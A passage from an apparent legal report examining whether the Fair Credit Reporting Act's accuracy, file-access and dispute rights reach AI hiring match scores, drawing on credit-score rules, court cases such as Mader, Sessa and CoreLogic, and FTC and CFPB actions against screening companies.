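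In 2022 the CFPB took the position, in another circular, that a lender may not give vaguer reasons because its algorithm is too complex to explain. The circular was not binding, but the duty to state reasons comes from the ECOA itself, so lenders would still have it if the CFPB withdrew the guidance. A hiring vendor could probably give reasons of similar quality for features such as missing skills or a junior job title. It would have more difficulty with embeddings, whose individual numbers mean nothing to a reader.

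The FCRA itself also gives loan applicants a right that job applicants lack. If a lender rejects an applicant based on outside information that did not come from a consumer reporting agency, it must tell the applicant, on written request, what kind of information it was.

Since July 2011, anyone who takes adverse action partly because of a credit score must also disclose the score. The notice must include the range of possible scores, the date, the company that supplied the score and usually no more than four key factors that lowered it, in order of importance. A similar notice for a match score might tell an applicant that she scored 2.5 out of 5, mainly because of a gap in employment and few matching skills, and she could then see that the gap was a mistake.

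But the rule probably does not cover match scores. The U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers* defines a credit score as a value or category from a statistical tool that a person who makes or arranges loans uses to predict "certain credit behaviors," such as default. An employer is not lending anything, and success in a job is not a credit behavior. The definition also lists the names "risk score" and "risk predictor," but these refer to the same kind of credit prediction, so they do not bring in scores about work. An employer or landlord that rejects someone because of an ordinary credit score would have to disclose it, so a renter with a poor credit score can learn more about why she was turned down than a job applicant with a poor match score.

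The same section uses broader wording in an exception that helps the agencies. When a person asks to see her file, the agency may leave out credit scores and "any other risk scores or predictors" relating to her. A vendor could argue that a match score is a predictor, even though it isn't a credit score. The employer's duty to send an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her has no such exception, so that copy may be the only one in which she is entitled to see her score.

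## What accuracy means for a predicted score, and the rights to see and dispute it

An applicant who believes a vendor's score underrates her can dispute the score itself under the FCRA only if it is inaccurate, and the Act does not define accuracy. Judges have interpreted the term mostly in cases about debts, where a person either owes the money or doesn't. A match score can be wrong in more ways. The vendor may have the wrong data about the applicant, its software may miscalculate, or the software may work as designed and still predict badly.

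### Inaccurate reports and reasonable procedures

Section 1681e(b) of the U.S. Code (2023) requires an agency preparing a consumer report to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information about the person. The rule governs the agency's methods and does not require a perfect report. But "maximum possible" is strong wording, so an agency that skips an inexpensive check will struggle to show that its procedures are reasonable.

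A person who sues must also show that the report was inaccurate. In *Mader v. Experian* (2023), the Second Circuit started from its earlier test, under which a report is inaccurate if it is patently incorrect or so misleading that one can expect it to do harm. A literally true entry can therefore be inaccurate. Suppose an applicant was a full-time master's student from 2022 to 2024, and the vendor's software tells the recruiter only that she had no job in those years. The entry is true, but the recruiter will probably assume she was out of work.

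In Michael Mader's lawsuit against Experian, appeals judges concluded that the Act covers only errors in information that is "objectively and readily verifiable." Mader had borrowed $18,000 to attend a seminary and later went bankrupt. The bankruptcy court released him from "all dischargeable debts" without saying which debts those were. He sued because Experian kept reporting that he owed $20,890 on the loan. Whether he still owed it depended on who had funded the loan program and on a phrase in the bankruptcy code that judges have read in different ways. The appeals judges consulted a dictionary from around 1970, which defined "accuracy" as freedom from error or "conformity to truth or to some standard or model." Mader lost his appeal because the status of his loan was not objectively and readily verifiable. The trial judge had found that he still owed the money, but the appeals judges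 did not decide that question.

Six months later, the Second Circuit's *Sessa v. Trans Union, LLC* (2023) made clear that the test still covers errors that come from the lender. Gia Sessa had leased a Subaru with an option to buy it for about $19,444 when the lease ended. A credit union reported that amount as a payment she had to make, and Trans Union listed it as a debt. The trial judge ruled for Trans Union, reasoning that an agency is liable only if its report does not match what the lender sent. The appeals judges rejected that reasoning because it would limit the Act to copying errors, and they noted that the lease plainly required no such payment. They sent the case back for the trial judge to consider Trans Union's procedures. A false entry violates the accuracy requirement only if the agency's procedures were unreasonable, and in 1997 the same court ruled for an agency that had made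 an error despite reasonable procedures.

Neither Mader nor Sessa had disputed the entry with the agency before suing. Both rulings bind only the trial courts in the Second Circuit's three states. The judges in Mader's case noted that other appeals courts also refuse to let consumers use the Act to contest whether a debt is legally valid. One of those courts is the Ninth Circuit, whose law governs the Eightfold case. None of these cases involved a prediction of how well someone would do a job.

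### Wrong data

Suppose a résumé parser drops an applicant's accounting degree, and the model gives her 2.5 instead of the 4.0 she would have received with it. This is the easiest kind of error to fit into the Act, because her university can confirm the degree and her résumé lists it.

An applicant could spot such a mistake in the sort of record Eightfold's parser produces. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Eightfold employees, explains that the parser removes names, locations and phone numbers, then sorts the rest into sections such as skills, experience and education. In the paper's example, a data scientist's résumé yields a list of 24 skills, including "Python," "Tableau" and "Strategy," which the data scientist could check in a minute.

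The rule covers information "concerning the individual," and a score of 2.5 computed without the applicant's accounting degree does not describe her. This is true even if the vendor never told the employer anything about a degree and the model really did produce 2.5 from the data it had. In Sessa's case, the Second Circuit asked whether the agency itself could readily verify the information. That test helps applicants, because the vendor can add the degree and rerun the model, while the applicant cannot. The vendor can do this only if it has kept the version of the model that scored her. A later version might give her 3.5, and nobody could say for certain how much the missing degree had lowered her score.

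It is harder to decide whether the vendor's procedures were reasonable. The judges in Mader's case said the Tenth Circuit, an appeals court based in Denver, requires agencies to look beyond the information they receive when it conflicts with their own records, is wrong on its face or comes from an unreliable source. A vendor could apply similar checks to its parser by flagging a job that ends before it starts or a master's degree with no earlier degree. It could also show applicants the extracted fields and ask them to correct any errors before they submit. A vendor that takes these steps and still misses an error has a good defense, and an even better one if the applicant typed the wrong date herself.

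### Wrong calculations and the Equifax scores

In the spring of 2022, Equifax's software miscalculated credit scores for about three weeks. *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax’s Motion To Dismiss* (Maatman, Riley and McCormack) attributes the problem to a coding error that followed a change to an old online platform, and reports that it affected roughly 12 percent of scores, some by 20 points or more. Equifax insists that the error changed no information in anyone's credit report, according to *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (Manins, 2026). If so, the data was correct but the calculation was wrong, the reverse of the dropped degree case.

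A Florida woman sued that August, and six other people joined her. *Equifax Seeks Dismissal In 'Glitch' Lawsuit* (National Mortgage Professional, 2023) reports their claims that the error had lowered their scores by between 26 and 170 points, so that lenders turned them down or offered worse terms. Before the error, a lender had preapproved the Florida woman for a car loan at $350 a month. She ended up paying $504 a month after Equifax sent out a score 130 points lower.

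Equifax asked the judge to dismiss the case in February 2023, making some arguments that a hiring vendor could also use. It said consumers can dispute facts in a credit report, such as a missed payment, but a credit score expresses "professional judgment" about a customer's prospects. It also argued that it was reasonable to read § 1681e(b) as not covering scores, and that a programming mistake could not be a willful violation. Judge Leigh Martin May, of the federal trial court in Atlanta, let the FCRA claim proceed on September 11, 2023. As Maatman and his coauthors describe the order, she found that the cases Equifax cited concerned scores that it had reported correctly but that people thought misleading. She took Equifax's statement that it had been replacing its old technology as a sign that it knew the system was out of date.

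The ruling went partly against the borrowers. They wanted an order making Equifax tell each affected person what it had misreported and to which companies. Judge May refused because she concluded that, under the Act, agencies like the FTC can seek such orders and private plaintiffs generally cannot. She also dismissed a negligence claim under Georgia law.

On August 17, 2026, Judge May gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) puts the number of people covered at about four million, or $25 each before lawyers' fees, and more if many people do not file a claim. The plaintiffs' lawyers call it the largest class settlement ever under the Act. Equifax denies liability, and a final hearing is set for January 22, 2027, according to *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting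 Class Action* (2026), an announcement by Gibbs Mura, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. If Judge May gives final approval, no court will rule on whether the scores were inaccurate under § 1681e(b).

Her 2023 order is still useful to job applicants because it let a claim proceed that treated a wrongly calculated score as an inaccuracy. The settlement covers people whose scores differed from what they would have been without the error. Identifying those people requires a correct score for each of them, which Equifax could find by running the right code on the same data. Hiring software can fail in the same way. If an update makes a vendor's model read years of experience as months, every experienced applicant's score falls, and the vendor can recover the correct scores by fixing the bug and rerunning the model.

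The same bug could also push an applicant whose own score is correct from 45th place to 85th. If the vendor sends the employer only scores, it has reported nothing false about her. If it also sends each applicant's rank, her rank of 85th is inaccurate information about her. Her legal position may therefore depend on whether the vendor reports ranks as well as scores.

Some scores have no single correct value. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) used a language model to rate candidates' probability of being hired on a 10-point scale, and averaged three runs for each rating because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If a vendor runs such a model once and gets a 3, when most runs would have given a 4, the vendor has not miscalculated. It could make its scores checkable by defining them as the average of, say, 20 runs. If it reports a single run without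 disclosing how much runs vary, an applicant could argue that the score is misleading.

### Wrong predictions

Now suppose the parser and the code both work perfectly, and 200 of the 1,000 applicants in the example would do the job well. The recruiters read 50 applications, 30 of them from those 200 people.

| | Would do the job well | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application read | 30 | 20 | 50 |
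| Application never read | 170 | 780 | 950 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

This is a good result for the employer, because if the recruiters had read 50 applications at random, they would have found about 10 good candidates instead of 30. But 170 people who would have done the job well scored too low for anyone to open their applications.

A score based on a probability does not rule out success, so the vendor did not necessarily get those 170 scores wrong. Suppose the model gave 100 of the unread applicants an 18 percent chance of doing well, and 18 of them would in fact do well. The model's estimate is exactly right for the group, even though those 18 people had low scores. A better model with more information might have distinguished them from the other 82. The first model is less informative, but that does not make any of its 18 percent estimates false.

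Nobody could check the 170 scores, because the employer never hired these applicants and there is no record of how they performed in the job. If one of them does well in a similar job elsewhere, that is evidence about a different employer and a different team. Under the Second Circuit's test, a court would almost certainly hold that none of the 170 scores is inaccurate merely because the applicant would have done well. Equifax's phrase "professional judgment" fits these scores, though it poorly describes a coding error.

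Applicants have a better argument if the vendor describes the score wrongly. If a recruiter's screen calls a 2.5 a low likelihood of success, most recruiters will take that to mean success in the job, which the vendor never measured if its model learned only from past interviews and offers. This is easy to verify because the vendor knows what data it used. A judge might answer that the applicant is complaining about the product's label, which is the same for everybody, and not about information concerning her. The label would be misleading in the legal sense only if it could be expected to cause harm, and a low score would probably hurt her under any label.

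An applicant could also show that the vendor's percentages are wrong for a whole group. If the vendor tells employers that people who score 2.5 have a 20 percent chance of success, but half of those hired with that score succeeded, the 20 percent figure looks false. This evidence would be weak, however, because employers hire few people with low scores, and those they do hire probably had something else in their favor.

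The woman whose degree was left out has a good claim that her score is inaccurate, even though she may well be one of the 780 applicants who would not have done the job well. The 170 who would have done it well have almost no such claim.

### What vendors measure

Vendors test their models, but the tests don't measure whether a score is accurate for one person. Anzenberg and his Eightfold colleagues compared Match Score with nine now-outdated language models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. They used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, and counted a candidate as successful if she got, for example, an on-site interview, an offer or the job. They did not measure job performance.

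Match Score did best, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.77 for the strongest language models. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1.0 is perfect. With 200 successful and 800 unsuccessful candidates, there are 160,000 such pairs, and a model with an AUC of 0.85 would put about 24,000 of them in the wrong order. AUC is a fair summary of the whole list, but nobody can tell from it whether a particular applicant is in the wrong place.

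The fairness results also concern groups. The team counted how many people in each group scored at or above the median. The figure was 64.2 percent among women and 59.9 percent among men, a ratio of 0.933. Regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. A model could achieve those rates while badly underrating many individual women, as long as it overrated enough others. The team also calls the score calibrated, another property that only a group can have, since it usually means that people with the same score succeed at the rate the score predicts.

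Eightfold ran the comparison on its own product and measured accuracy against employers' decisions. If recruiters could see Match Scores when they chose whom to interview, some candidates got interviews because of their scores, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. An agency defending its procedures would still want a study like this, since it shows that the vendor tests its model and that the alternatives did worse. The study would be much less useful for showing that one person's score of 2.5 was right.

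### What an applicant can see in her file

An applicant who wants to know why she scored 2.5 can ask the vendor for her file. If the vendor is a consumer reporting agency, 15 U.S.C. § 1681g requires it to disclose all the information in the file at the time of the request. The vendor must also name its sources and everyone who obtained a report on her for employment purposes in the past two years, or for other purposes, such as renting, in the past year.

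The exception for credit scores and "any other risk scores or predictors" limits only the first of these duties. Even if a match score is a predictor, the vendor would still have to tell her where it got its data and which employers received reports. For someone like Kistler, who has applied through several companies' websites, the list of employers could be the most revealing part of the file.

The exception's wording is also open to argument. If "risk" describes both "scores" and "predictors," the exception covers only predictions of risk, such as default or fraud. A vendor would argue that a bad hire is also a risk. An applicant would answer that a score meant to find the best candidates doesn't measure risk. Courts have more room to accept the applicant's reading because the section's definition of "credit score," which mentions risk predictors, applies only to a different subsection.

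On either reading, the vendor would have difficulty withholding the input data. Her accounting degree is not a prediction, and neither is a list of skills that software copied from her résumé. A predicted next job title is one, and an inferred label such as "introvert" is somewhere in between. So she could probably see most of the model's inputs but not its output. Seeing the inputs would still help her, because she is most likely to find an error she can prove there.

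A vendor has to disclose only what is in an applicant's file when she asks, so one that scores a résumé and erases everything the next day may have little or nothing to show her. A vendor that keeps applications for reuse would have more to show.

A vendor can refuse to tell an applicant her score, but the employer must still give it to her, because the copy of the report that the employer owes her before a rejection has no such exception. Under § 1681e(c), an agency may not forbid an employer to show a person her report if the employer has taken adverse action based on it. Read literally, this protects disclosure only after a rejection, so a vendor might write a contract that keeps scores confidential until then. Such a contract would not excuse the employer from its statutory duty to provide the copy beforehand.

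The difference probably comes from history rather than design. The exception for scores makes sense for credit bureaus because separate rules cover disclosing their credit scores to people who ask. Those rules do not cover a company that scores only job applicants, but the exception still applies to its match scores.

### The CrimSAFE file request

A Connecticut case shows how much a file can matter and how a request for one can fail. In 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in her building so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury in an accident, could live with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, checked him with CrimSAFE, a CoreLogic product that searches criminal records using criteria the landlord sets. The on-site staff saw only the words "Record(s) Found" and turned him down. They told Arroyo to get the report from the screening company, according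 to the trial court's decision, *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023).

The Second Circuit's *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026) recounts the full sequence of events. A court had made Arroyo the conservator of her son Mikhail, putting her in charge of his affairs. In June 2016 she sent CoreLogic an incomplete form and a copy of her certificate, which stated that it was invalid without the court's impressed seal. The seal did not show on the copy. In September, CoreLogic told her it needed a power of attorney from Mikhail, which he was not capable of giving. It did not agree to accept the certificate with a visible seal until November, after she had relayed a lawyer's advice. She sent another copy without a visible seal and did not respond to three calls about it.

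In December she learned from WinnResidential that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. The charge was no longer pending by April 2017, and Mikhail moved in that June, 14 months after the rejection.

After a ten-day trial, the judge ruled that CoreLogic had violated the Act between June and November 2016 by asking for a document that Arroyo could not legally produce. The judge awarded $1,000, plus $3,000 in punitive damages. On February 20, 2026, the Second Circuit reversed. The court held that an agency must disclose a file only to someone who provides proper identification, and that Arroyo had not done so even after CoreLogic explained what it needed. She therefore could not show that the impossible request had kept the file from her.

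The court rejected CoreLogic's argument that a late file had caused no real harm. An earlier disclosure would have let Arroyo get the charge dismissed sooner, and that was enough of an injury for a federal lawsuit. Other applicants can use that reasoning, particularly if a vendor delays until a job is gone. But CrimSAFE had reported a real charge, so Arroyo had no error to correct. She needed the file to find out what the record was and go to the court that could remove it, whereas an applicant who learns that her match score is 2.5 has no comparable authority to ask for a change.

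Arroyo also lost her claim that CrimSAFE discriminated against Hispanic renters. The judges held that CoreLogic had not caused the rejection, because WinnResidential chose which records counted and made the decision. A vendor whose model determines which features count would find that defense harder to use.

### Disputing a score

A person may dispute the accuracy or completeness of "any item of information" in her file. Under § 1681i of the U.S. Code, *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, the agency must then carry out a reasonable reinvestigation without charge. It must delete or correct any item that it finds to be wrong or incomplete, or that it cannot verify.

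The dispute procedure is designed for information supplied by someone other than the applicant. Within five business days, the agency must pass the dispute on to whoever provided the item, usually a lender. When a parser drops a degree from a résumé, the applicant herself provided the information. The vendor needs only to compare its record with her résumé, which should take minutes. It could then add the degree and rescore her, which would bring her score to 4.0.

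Disputing the prediction itself is harder. An applicant could argue that, under the rule about items an agency cannot verify, the vendor must delete her score because nobody can verify that she would do badly in the job. The vendor would reply that the item is the model's output, which it can verify by running the model again. A court would probably agree with the vendor, since otherwise anyone could erase any prediction by objecting to it. Even winning might not help her much, because an applicant with no score could end up at the bottom of the list or off it.

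The credit score rules lend a little support to the idea that people can dispute scores. Under these rules, an agency need not process disputes about credit scores that another company developed, but this exemption doesn't cover an agency that develops or modifies scores itself. Congress would have had little reason to write the exemption if agencies never had to process disputes about scores. However, Congress wrote it for credit scores, so an applicant could use it only as an analogy.

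The deadlines suit credit files better than hiring. The vendor has 30 days to investigate a dispute, or up to 45 if the applicant sends relevant information during the first 30, and then five business days to send her the results. If she disputes her score on the day the employer sends her the copy of her report, the results could arrive more than seven weeks later. The employer must wait a reasonable time before rejecting her, but § 1681i doesn't require it to wait for the vendor.

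A vendor that deletes the disputed item within three business days and promptly tells the applicant by telephone can skip some of the paperwork. It may also end a reinvestigation early if it reasonably decides that the dispute is frivolous, including when the applicant has not given enough information to investigate. An applicant who writes only that her score of 2.5 is too low risks having her dispute dismissed this way, though the vendor must give its reasons and identify what it needs from her.

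If the vendor deletes an item, she can ask it to notify any employer that received the item in a report within the past two years. The employer doesn't have to reconsider its decision. If the vendor keeps the item, she may add a short statement to her file, which the vendor can limit to 100 words if it helps her write it. Later reports containing the item must mark it as disputed and include the statement or a summary. This could sway a recruiter who opens her application, but a recruiter who stops reading 350 places above her won't see it.

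She can also ask how the vendor checked the item, and the vendor must describe its procedure within 15 days. If she disputed a missing degree, the vendor would answer that someone compared the record with her résumé. If she disputed a prediction, it could truthfully answer that it ran the model again and got 2.5.

A correction is most useful when the vendor keeps the file and scores her again for another employer. Even then the error may return, because she will probably upload the same résumé and the parser may drop the degree again. The agency must have reasonable procedures to stop deleted information from reappearing, but that rule may not cover a degree that the software failed to record. She would have a better argument under § 1681e(b), since by then the vendor knows that its parser misreads her résumé.

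## What the FTC and CFPB have done about screening companies and data brokers

The FTC and the CFPB can sue a screening vendor without waiting for an applicant to discover an error. Neither agency appears to have brought an FCRA case over a match score, but they have pursued background-check companies, tenant screeners and people-search sites. Several of those companies also said the Act did not apply to them.

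Few of these cases are contested in court. The FTC's commissioners vote that they have "reason to believe" a company is breaking the law, and the FTC or the Department of Justice then files a complaint along with a settlement the company has already accepted. According to the CFPB's *TransUnion Rental Screening Solutions, Inc. and Trans Union LLC*, a judge entered the order in that 2023 case six days after the agencies filed it. Companies can settle without admitting anything, so the orders are good evidence of how the FTC reads the Act but weak evidence of how a court would.

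The government can collect civil penalties under the Act only for knowing violations that form a pattern or practice. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), filed against the tenant screener RentGrow, gives the current maximum as $4,983 per violation and counts each failure to comply separately. If a hiring vendor scored 1,000 applicants without the required certifications, the theoretical maximum would be almost $5 million. But a vendor that honestly believed the Act did not cover its software would deny breaking the law knowingly, and that defense would be fairly good until a court or an agency told the vendor that the Act applied.

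### Disclaimers and advertising

In 2011 FTC staff investigated Social Intelligence, which searched social networks for public information about job applicants and sold reports to employers. *Social Intelligence Corporation* (Mithal, 2011), the letter closing the investigation, classified the company as a consumer reporting agency because it assembled or evaluated information that employers used in deciding whom to hire. The staff took no further action after reviewing the company's compliance policies. The letter applied the accuracy requirement to social media posts even though they were public, so the requirement could also cover a hiring vendor that adds public profiles to applications.

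The FTC alleged that from 2008 to 2010 the people-search site Spokeo sold subscriptions to recruiters, with a section of its website for them and the slogan "Explore Beyond the Resume." Its profiles drew on hundreds of sources and could include a person's hobbies, religion, ethnicity and photos. In 2012 Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle charges that it had not verified who its customers were, ensured accuracy or told employers about their legal duties. It was the FTC's first case about the sale of internet and social media data for hiring.

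Filiquarian sold 99-cent phone apps for searching criminal records. The company stated in disclaimers that its products were not for employment screening and did not comply with the FCRA. But one of its ads recommended an app to employers who wanted to quickly check a job candidate for a criminal record. In 2013, the FTC alleged that the disclaimers could not protect the company because it advertised and expected this use. A year earlier, the FTC had publicly warned the developers of six apps that a disclaimer does not help if they have reason to believe customers use their reports for hiring.

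The FTC made the same argument against two more people-search sites, Instant Checkmate and TruthFinder, in 2023. Both had disclaimers, but the FTC said they bought search advertising on phrases such as "pre-employment screening" and "best background check for landlords." Instant Checkmate had already settled a similar case in 2014. The new order required the companies to pay $5.8 million and set up a program to regularly review whether, and to what extent, they are operating as consumer reporting agencies.

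These cases are consistent with the Second Circuit's reasoning in Kidd v. Thomson Reuters, where the company policed its customers instead of relying on a disclaimer. But they do not resolve a hiring vendor's argument that it only supplies a tool. Filiquarian also sold software, but it came with criminal records from an affiliated company. The companies in these cases all gathered information from outside sources, so the FTC did not have to decide whether a company that only analyzes an employer's own applications is assembling or evaluating information.

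### Wrong records and wrong people

The Act clearly applied to HireRight, which sold ordinary background checks to thousands of employers. The FTC alleged that it reported convictions that courts had expunged, listed the same offense more than once and sometimes sent employers another person's record. It also refused to investigate disputes from applicants who had no copy of their report, telling them to request one first. HireRight paid $2.6 million in 2012, in the FTC's first case against an employment background-check company. In another case, a tenant screener that had rejected people's requests for their files paid a $100,000 penalty, according to the FTC.

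The FTC's case against RealPage concerned the software the company used to match rental applicants to criminal records. The agency alleged that from 2012 to 2017 RealPage required an exact match only for the last name and accepted approximate matches on the rest. A search for Anthony Jones, born on October 15, 1967, would also return records for Antony, Antonio and Antoinette Jones with the same birthday. A strict rule can miss a genuine record if a clerk misspelled the name, but RealPage also had no procedure for assessing how accurate its matches were.

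RealPage paid $3 million but disputed the charges. In a statement published by Inman (2018), it complained that the FTC had singled it out for a problem the whole industry faces because most courts leave Social Security and driver's license numbers out of their public records. It also claimed that the FTC could not name a single tenant whom RealPage had linked to the wrong record. The missing identifiers explain why matching is difficult, but not why RealPage failed to check its results. The lack of a named tenant would matter more if a renter had sued, because she would have to show that her own report was wrong, whereas the FTC's case was mainly about procedures.

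AppFolio bought its criminal and eviction records from another company and, the FTC alleged, did not adequately check them. Some belonged to people with a different name or birthdate than the applicant, and some were more than seven years old, which is too old to report unless they are convictions. AppFolio settled for $4.25 million in 2020. Similarly, a hiring vendor that buys profile data could not simply blame its supplier if the data described somebody else.

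TransUnion's rental screening unit obtained eviction records from LexisNexis. The FTC and the CFPB alleged that it often listed several stages of one eviction case as separate events, making renters appear to have more evictions than they did. They also alleged that it labeled sums a landlord had only claimed as "Judgment Amount" and sometimes reported that a landlord had won a case that a court had dismissed. Most of these entries were based on real information but presented it in a false or misleading way. The $15 million settlement was the largest in any FTC tenant-screening case. The order also requires the company to publish a sample rejection letter that prompts landlords to share the report and explain their decision, although the Act does not require landlords to do either.

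In the most recent action, the Department of Justice sued RentGrow on behalf of the FTC in July 2026, and a court has since entered the settlement, according to GRC Report's *RentGrow to Pay $2.25 Million to Resolve Tenant Screening Allegations*. Like TransUnion's unit, RentGrow allegedly made one case look like several, even when its supplier had grouped the records correctly. One report listed six records for a renter who had two.

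The Department of Justice also alleged that RentGrow used a LexisNexis database of past addresses and middle names to match people to court records, but did not mention the database when people asked for their files. A renter could see the eviction record but not the old address that linked it to her. For a hiring vendor, the comparable information would be the data its software used to link an online profile to an applicant.

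RentGrow labeled some disputes "invalid" and took no further action on them. When a renter got an error corrected but still failed the landlord's criteria for another reason, the company wrote to her that it had notified the landlord of the update. But it had told the landlord only that her screening result had not changed. If she had known that, she could have asked RentGrow to send the landlord the correction, or explained it to the landlord herself.

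| Company | Duties at issue under the Act | Payment | Main changes required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Intelligence, 2011 | None charged | None | None |
| Spokeo, 2012 | Permitted uses, accuracy, notices to users | $800,000 | No further violations |
| HireRight, 2012 | Accuracy, access to files, disputes, notice of public records | $2.6 million | Investigate disputes from people who have no copy of their report |
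| Filiquarian, 2013 | Permitted uses, accuracy, notices to users | None announced | Supply reports only for permitted uses and inform users of their duties |
| RealPage, 2018 | Accuracy | $3 million | Accuracy procedures and compliance reporting |
| AppFolio, 2020 | Accuracy, age of records | $4.25 million | Accuracy procedures and no eviction or non-conviction records over seven years old |
| Instant Checkmate and TruthFinder, 2023 | Permitted uses, accuracy, disputes | $5.8 million | Regular review of whether they are consumer reporting agencies |
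| TransUnion's rental unit, 2023 | Accuracy, naming sources | $11 million to consumers and a $4 million penalty | Keep out sealed and duplicate records, and name vendors |
| RentGrow, 2026 | Accuracy, access to files, disputes | $2.25 million | Prevent duplicates and stop misleading renters about corrections |

### No case about whether a score predicts anything

None of these cases tested whether a score predicts how a tenant or employee will behave. The RentGrow case came closest, because the company's reports included a finding that the renter met, conditionally met or did not meet the landlord's criteria. One renter failed because of 15 criminal charges listed across seven records. She disputed the report, saying none of the records was hers. RentGrow removed all 15 charges, and its finding changed from denial to acceptance. The government treated the finding as a result of the wrong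 records and did not ask whether people who fail such criteria are worse tenants, which was arguably a question for the landlords who set them.

The RealPage case concerned the accuracy of an algorithm that matched applicants to criminal records. Each match could be checked, since a record either belongs to Anthony Jones or it doesn't. The FTC could use the same approach on a hiring vendor's résumé parser, or on software that links an applicant to a GitHub account. A match score can't be checked this way, for the same reasons that an individual prediction is so hard to dispute.

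The FTC can also sue under the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. It did so against TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate, whose advertising promised the "MOST ACCURATE information available to the public" even though their suppliers expressly disclaimed accuracy. A vendor might face a similar charge if it advertised its score as a prediction of job performance but had tested it only against interview decisions. The FTC would not need to prove that the vendor was a consumer reporting agency.

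In November 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, complained to the FTC about HireVue. HireVue's software assessed recorded job interviews, partly by analyzing candidates' faces, and the company claimed it could measure traits such as "cognitive ability" and "emotional intelligence." EPIC (2021) argued that the tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. Bloomberg Law reported EPIC's allegation that the algorithms were secret "even to HireVue itself, in some cases."

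The FTC complaint about HireVue relied on the FTC Act, not the FCRA, according to Bloomberg Law. Under the FCRA, HireVue could have invoked the exclusion for a company's own experiences with a consumer, since it collected the interviews itself. The FTC never announced a case. The complaint may have had some effect, since HireVue dropped facial analysis in January 2021 and acknowledged the public outcry over it, but it led to no ruling on the rest of the software.

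### The CFPB's attempt to extend the Act

The CFPB issued two advisory opinions in January 2024. One stated that background-check companies need procedures to keep duplicate, expunged and sealed records out of their reports, and to include the outcome of a court case when it is available. The other stated that people can request their files without using any special words, and that the company must name the original source of a record and any vendor that passed it on. The opinions mostly restated requirements that the agencies had already accused HireRight and TransUnion of violating.

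The proposed rule on data brokers, published that December, went much further. Data brokers collect and sell personal information, and many claim to be outside the Act because they sell for purposes such as marketing. The CFPB proposed to treat several kinds of data as consumer reports:

- Information about a person's credit history, credit score, debt payments or income would have counted whatever the broker expected the buyer to do with it, since lenders and others typically use it to decide eligibility.
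- Names, addresses and similar identifiers would have counted if a consumer reporting agency had collected them, even in part, to prepare consumer reports. Credit bureaus had long sold such "credit header" data outside the Act.
- Any other information would have counted if the buyer actually used it to decide eligibility, whether or not the seller knew.

The second item would have changed the status of many lists of past addresses, which FTC staff had allowed companies to sell for finding people. The third would have been vulnerable in court because it conflicts with the Second Circuit's holding that a supplier must specifically intend to furnish consumer reports.

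For hiring vendors, the most important part was probably the proposed definition of "assembling or evaluating." It would have covered gathering or keeping information about consumers, as well as assessing it or making a judgment about it. A vendor would have found it hard to argue that a score of 2.5 involves no judgment. As a regulation adopted after public comment, the definition would also have helped a plaintiff more than a circular does, though judges would still have had to decide for themselves whether it fit the statute.

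### The withdrawals of 2025

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents. *CFPB Withdraws Several Guidance Documents for FCRA and Consumer Reporting Agencies*, by the background-check company ClearStar, lists 12 that concerned consumer reporting. The 12 included the circular on algorithmic scores, both January 2024 opinions and a 2021 opinion against matching records to people by name alone.

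The CFPB gave several reasons for withdrawing the guidance. It said it would now issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so would reduce the burden on companies. It was also cutting back enforcement, so it had less need for interpretations. It argued that because companies knew guidance was not binding, nobody had relied on it enough to justify keeping it. It also objected that some documents departed from the statute or imposed burdens without the public comment process that a rule requires. Calling guidance burdensome is in some tension with calling it harmless to remove, though a cautious company may well follow advice it could legally ignore.

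Three days later the CFPB withdrew the data broker proposal. The proposal was already going through public comment, so the CFPB gave other reasons. It wrote that a rule was not "necessary or appropriate at this time" and that the proposal did not match its current interpretation of the Act, which it was revising. Privacy and consumer groups, including Consumer Reports, replied that brokers would go on selling sensitive information about nearly every American, sometimes to scammers. This is a serious argument for having a rule, but it does not show that the Act's 1970 definitions support every part of this one.

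The CFPB also reversed its position on state laws. The FCRA bars states from regulating certain subjects that it covers. In 2022 the CFPB read that bar narrowly, so that a state could, for example, forbid reporting companies to include evictions or arrests. In October 2025 the agency reinterpreted the FCRA as generally overriding state laws on broad areas of credit reporting, reasoning that Congress wanted national standards.

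Consumer advocates answer that Congress listed specific subjects and left the rest to the states. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, gave this view some support in 2022 when it rejected a broad reading in a case about Maine's limits on reporting medical debt. The new interpretation is also non-binding guidance, like the guidance the CFPB had withdrawn five months earlier. It fits the agency's stated policy only in that it reduces burdens on companies.

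### What withdrawing guidance changes

The withdrawals did not change the FCRA, which only Congress can amend. The statute's definitions of a consumer report and a consumer reporting agency are the same as they were before the CFPB wrote its circular. Companies never had to follow the guidance, which was not binding, or the data broker rule, which was only a proposal.

The government sued RentGrow 14 months after the CFPB withdrew its opinions on duplicate records and undisclosed vendors, and accused the company of violations in both areas. The complaint cites the statute for each duty and does not rely on the opinions. This suggests that screening companies that stopped worrying about duplicates in May 2025 made a mistake.

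The circular on algorithmic scores contained the CFPB director's instructions to staff. Those no longer apply, so the agency is less likely to investigate a company like Eightfold. A vendor can also cite the reversal as evidence that its reading of the Act was reasonable, which may help it avoid the higher damages for willful violations. Withdrawal matters most where the statute is least clear, and the statute is not very clear on match scores. It matters less for errors such as listing one eviction twice, which RentGrow's lawyers would have struggled to defend as accurate with or without an advisory opinion.

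### The two agencies in 2026

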